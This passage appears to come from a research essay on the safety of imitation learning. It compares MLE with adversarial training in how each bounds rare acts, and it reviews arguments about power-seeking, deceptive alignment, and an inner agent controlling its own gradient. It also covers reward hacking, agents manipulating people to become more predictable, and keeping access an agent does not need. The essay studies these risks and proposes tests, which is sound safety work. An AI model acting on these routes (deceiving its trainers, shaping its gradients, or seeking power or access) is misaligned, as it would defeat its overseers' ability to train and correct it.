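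Current imitators are far from such a match. When Ma and colleagues reran GAD, the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's 89% of the time. If two distributions are $\epsilon$ apart, no score can rank a sample from one above a sample from the other more than $\frac12 + \epsilon - \frac12\epsilon^2$ of the time, so the average distance was at least 0.53. Much of that may come from harmless differences in style and length, but a distance of 0.53 still allows the probability of an event to differ by up to 53 percentage points between student and teacher, which rules out very little. The limit also weakens over many conversations. If each of 1,000 independent conversations is within 0.001 of the demonstrators, an event that depends on all of them can still be up to 63 percentage points more likely than it would be with the demonstrators.

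How a model uses this allowance depends on its training. A model that copies its data imperfectly will probably spread its errors over many acts, most of them pointless. But in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that maximizes a reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy. They prove that it makes an action more likely than the trusted policy does only if that action maximizes the reward. If seizing power earned the most reward, the agent would use its whole allowance to make that more likely.

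### What an undemonstrated act costs

Adversarial training can have an advantage here, because the reverse KL penalizes undemonstrated acts much more than the forward KL does. Suppose that the model gives an act a probability of 1%. The table shows how much this act alone adds to each divergence, in nats:

| How often demonstrators do it | Forward KL (MLE) | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
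| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.010 | 0.151 | 0.003 |

The forward KL averages over the demonstrators' text, so if a model gives 1% probability to an act that demonstrators rarely take, the forward KL penalizes it only for taking that 1% away from other acts. Once the act is rare among demonstrators, the penalty stops rising. Under the reverse KL, the penalty keeps rising as the act gets rarer. This advantage comes from the direction of the KL, and not every adversarial method has it. GAIL's divergence, for example, hardly changes between an act that demonstrators take one time in a million and one they take one time in a billion.

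The preference for text that the model imitates well also helps. In the example with two openings, continuations absent from the demonstrations make up 40% of the answers under MLE, 18% under GAIL and 3% under the reverse KL.

In practice, the penalty is smaller than these figures suggest. An ideal discriminator gives the one-in-a-million act log odds of −9.2. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if the other seven answers have equal scores, the act's advantage is about −2.6 whether it scores 2 points below them or 9. The model must also produce an act before the discriminator can penalize it. GAD samples about 3 million answers in its two adversarial epochs, so an act with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear. MLE lowers the probability of every alternative to the demonstrated token, even those the model has never produced,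 but only after text that a demonstrator wrote.

### Guarantees, and a penalty that points the wrong way

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator with a formal guarantee about rare events. The imitator maintains a weighted set of models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. If the leading models give an action 11%, 15%, 22%, 30% and 44%, the imitator takes it 11% of the time. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. In a simulation of choosing restaurants for demanding clients, the imitator made about 487 such requests in 32,768 steps and never lost a client.

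The KL from the imitator to the demonstrator, the reverse direction, provably grows more slowly than the number of steps. An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is therefore unlikely under the imitator too. The bound is extremely loose. With the settings of the restaurant example, it falls below 1 only for events with probability below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models considered, and nobody knows how to run a close approximation of this imitator at the scale of a language model.

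Developers instead often add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, as GAD and RARO do. Cohen and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit the KL from the new policy to the demonstrators. MLE makes the KL from the demonstrators to the reference model small, and the penalty keeps the KL from the new policy to the reference model small. Suppose demonstrators never perform an act, but the reference model gives it a probability of one in 10,000 because its data can't rule the act out. A new policy that always performs the act has a KL of only 9.2 nats to the reference model but an infinite KL to the demonstrators.

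They tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, playing a teacher in a conversation. The teacher received a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and its total KL from the original model could not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better 89% of the time. Even a budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that silent teachers are that common in the training data. A discriminator that compares the teacher directly with real conversations could detect the silence, which is another advantage of adversarial imitation over a KL penalty, provided the discriminator's input includes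 the relevant behavior.

### The argument from resemblance to humans

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had such control. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a human, while training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from one.

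In response to Cohen and Hutter, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people may have lacked the ability, rather than the will, to take control of humanity. If so, the data contain no evidence of what a person would do with that ability. Another commenter replied that extra wealth soon loses its value to people, so few would take the risks needed to gain control. The objection weakens the inference from human history to how a model with much greater abilities than any human would behave, though it doesn't affect the point that few people would want extinction.

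Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments for the opposite view, several of which involve a part of the network that pursues its own goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that predicting accurately requires deciding what to think about. The part that makes these decisions would aim to predict accurately, and taking over the world's resources might be the best way to do that. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs to model only how its choices affect the computation up to the next prediction. It has never observed its choices affecting anything else, and a model that included such effects would be more complex.

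In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a network able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter restate this as claiming that the network's planner would then seek control. They answer that producing a plan doesn't carry it out. If the network simulates a person who plans to order computers by email, nothing in the network sends the emails.

Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is a more elaborate possibility. An agent inside the network imitates well during training to keep its goals from being changed, then pursues those goals once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter respond that imitation gives such an agent no reason to form beliefs about anything after the next update. They add that during training the agent would only approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts humans. A constant could do that, so training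 should gradually repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

Two of the arguments concern what the model infers about its data. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" at a critical moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose our world from some distribution of worlds, and a hypothesis that draws from that distribution directly, without the beings, is simpler. In a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, a model infers that its text is the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. The answer to this argument is that a human author doesn't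 know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe a takeover without giving a plan that works.

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes the argument most relevant to power-seeking. It argues that because people make decisions by planning, a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn to plan too, but probably not in exactly the same way. A person might plan only a limited time ahead or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, since the errors may be harmless and developers could restrict training to models that don't plan.

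Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, which shows that people's planning is far from unlimited. Someone may revise a paper for hours but doesn't take over the world to make sure it is good. This argument is convincing where the data shows the limits of people's planning, but weaker where those limits didn't affect what people did. On a task that takes an hour, a planner that looks ten years ahead may make the same choices as one that looks ahead forever.

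### How a learned reward changes the answers

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Adversarial imitation combines the two by using reinforcement learning to reward resemblance to the demonstrators. Their main argument still applies if the discriminator can detect every relevant difference. But a real discriminator makes mistakes and is shown only part of what the model does, so training pushes the model to match the demonstrators only in that part. In RARO and RAL, for example, the discriminator is not shown the model's reasoning.

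The answer about the unsent emails depends heavily on the training being supervised. In next-token training, a simulated plan affects the output only to the extent that this helps predict what a person wrote. In on-policy training, a plan that leads to a higher-scoring answer becomes more likely, so training rewards the model for acting on its plans. The plans may be harmless, such as an outline for a grant abstract, but the model then has the connection between planning and acting that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

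The answer to his earlier argument holds up better for models that only write text than for agents that use tools. A text-only model still only needs to represent the rest of its answer and the discriminator's score, not the outside world. An agent that uses tools observes how its actions affect files and people, and these effects can change its reward, so a world model that includes them is more useful.

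Deceptive alignment also becomes harder to rule out. The next-token loss has a target at every position, and its gradient is zero only if the model already gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1. GRPO's gradient depends on differences in reward between the model's own answers, so an agent inside the network that could make all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward would receive no update apart from the KL penalty. Cohen and Hutter's claim that the agent couldn't control its own gradient therefore no longer follows, although controlling it this way would take considerable skill and knowledge of the training method, and there is no evidence that current models do it.

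The answers to Christiano and Branwen carry over more easily, because they concern which explanation best fits human data, and developers also train discriminators on such data by supervised learning. But those answers assume that the demonstrators are human. GAD's demonstrations come from GPT-5-Chat and some of RARO's come from GPT-5, so the history of human behavior gives little assurance about models trained on them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect that a purely predictive model would not seize resources to make better predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They therefore consider it risky to have a model predict the output of other AI systems.

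### Accepting a loss now for control later

An agent that acts in the world while it learns could also make its imitation task easier, for example by installing cameras to observe people or pushing them into more predictable routines. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches what a person would do in the same situation, and it matches 70% of the time. If it spends ten steps making people more predictable, earns nothing during those steps and then matches 95% of the time, it earns more total discounted reward in an endless task than it would have by continuing at 70%, provided the discount factor is above about 0.97.

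Behavior cloning on a fixed dataset doesn't create this incentive. The loss penalizes installing cameras because the demonstrators didn't do it, and the developer scores the model on data collected before any manipulation. Occupancy matching also removes most of the incentive if the discriminator receives the full history. An ideal discriminator can then distinguish every later step from the demonstrations, because the history still includes the installation of the cameras. The incentive is strongest when the reward compares each action with what a person would do in the agent's current situation, regardless of how the agent got there. Such a strategy would be hard to discover by trial and error, since it improves the score only after a long period of worse scores.

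### Imitators with more than human abilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect models trained on human text to absorb human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Such a model learns to imitate the writing of many different people, and a prompt can evoke a character that deceives others or resists instructions. This can happen even if training never rewards power-seeking, so the concern applies to MLE as much as to adversarial imitation.

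They also doubt that imitation keeps a model at a human level of ability. A language model learns from almost all written text, which covers more than any one person knows. It can search faster than people, write its own software tools and run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. This weakens the argument from human history, because ordinary ambition has different consequences in an agent with these advantages. Cohen is an author of both papers. The two papers' conclusions are compatible for a model with human abilities, since people with ordinary ambitions rarely gain much control over others. They are harder to reconcile for a much more capable model.

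A learned reward adds another way for an agent to exceed its demonstrators. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) notes that an agent trained on a reward inferred from games of Go could learn more about playing well than the games contain. This is possible because the agent pursues the inferred goal in positions the players never reached. The same generalization could produce strategies for gaining power that no demonstrator used. Such generalization requires a reward that stays fixed and keeps favoring better play. In GAIL, by contrast, the discriminator is retrained to distinguish the agent from the demonstrators, so it would lower the reward of an agent that won more often than they did.

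### Decisions that a parameter can redirect

Several theorems support the idea that capable agents tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended this to procedures that aren't optimal. A procedure takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameter such that, for every $\theta$,

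$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad p(B \mid \phi\theta) > p(A \mid \phi\theta).$$

Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes. The player can go left and die, or go right and then reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent picks the outcome with the highest value, and the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Death gets the highest value in two of these and a fruit in the other four. The agent therefore survives under most assignments, even without a special desire to live, because survival leads to more outcomes.

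A decision procedure can be retargetable without maximizing anything. For example, a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1 is retargetable, and it survives for the other five. A procedure that picks an outcome at random is also retargetable. A procedure that always chooses death is not, because no parameter changes its decision.

Whether an algorithm is retargetable also depends on what it can learn. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple, the older algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items could not make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is retargetable. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally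 be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents that seek power under most rewards.

In these theorems, "most" refers only to most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that such results describe tendencies across possible objectives, not facts about any particular agent. It also notes Turner's own warning that trained policies don't necessarily optimize their reward.

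### The demonstrations as the parameter

In imitation, the parameter of the training procedure is the set of demonstrations. Suppose demonstrators playing Pac-Man die 60% of the time, reach the cherry 30% of the time and reach the apple 10% of the time. A perfect imitator does the same, so it dies more often than it survives. If we swap the labels for death and the cherry in the data, the imitator survives 70% of the time. Of the six ways to assign the three frequencies to the three outcomes, four make survival more likely than death. Perfect imitation is therefore retargetable under both MLE and adversarial training.

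The theorem doesn't show that perfect imitation is dangerous, because it counts all rearrangements of the data equally and a developer doesn't pick one at random. Most rearrangements of human data would describe a world in which, for instance, people seize control of companies as often as they now buy groceries. Actual human demonstrations are one very unusual arrangement, and we can examine them. They show people protecting their lives, saving money and seeking promotion, but also accepting dismissal and handing over authority. An imitator should reproduce this mixture, regardless of what would happen under other arrangements.

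*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) is an attempt to connect the theorems to actual training. It covers only the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. Under its assumptions, most of these favor avoiding shutdown when a new situation offers the agent that choice. This is closer to the worry about imitation than the theorems are, since many rewards explain the same demonstrations and differ in other situations. But the argument assumes that the agent has acquired one of these rewards as its goal, and that it more likely acquired the more common kind. A network trained by imitation may generalize from how people behave in similar situations without having any such goal.

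The inner loop of adversarial training has a different parameter, the discriminator's current reward, which is retargetable in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example, the demonstrators die 60% of the time. If the policy starts by choosing each outcome equally often, an ideal discriminator's log odds are 0.59 for death, −0.11 for the cherry and −1.20 for the apple. If the developer freezes this reward and trains the policy fully, the policy always dies. If the discriminator mistakenly gave the apple the highest reward, the policy would always reach the apple. A better reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the reward more reliably, even where the reward is wrong.

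Retraining corrects this. Once the policy always dies, the log odds for death fall to −0.51, and the two neglected outcomes have higher rewards. With small enough steps, the policy settles at the demonstrators' frequencies, where all three rewards are zero. So the inner loop can be retargetable while the procedure as a whole stays anchored to its data. In VARL's test with a flawed verifier, a discriminator kept reward hacking near 1%, which suggests that such an anchor can work in practice when the discriminator can detect the exploit.

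Retraining the discriminator can't anchor an agent to human demonstrations if the discriminator can't observe the outcome that matters. Suppose an agent can stop after finishing a task or keep one of fifty kinds of extra access, and the discriminator evaluates only the finished work. If extra access ever improves that work, reinforcement learning favors keeping it, and retraining the discriminator never corrects this. Freezing the discriminator also removes the anchor, as does deployment, when retraining stops and the model may meet situations unlike those in training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that this kind of reasoning is more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance of gaining near-absolute power. Human demonstrations provide the least guidance in those situations.

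The main experiments with SequenceMatch, GAD, RARO, RAL and VARL measured accuracy, diversity, resemblance to the demonstrations and reward hacking. They didn't test whether a model resists shutdown or keeps access it doesn't need. A researcher could test for unneeded access in a simulated office where human demonstrators accept extra permissions in, say, 10% of tasks. The researcher would train copies of the same model by MLE, by RLVR and against each of two discriminators, only one of which has the permissions in its input. If imitating the demonstrations anchors the model's behavior, the models trained by MLE and against the discriminator with that input should accept extra permissions in about 10% of tasks. The rate should rise with RLVR and the other discriminator if extra permissions improve the visible work.
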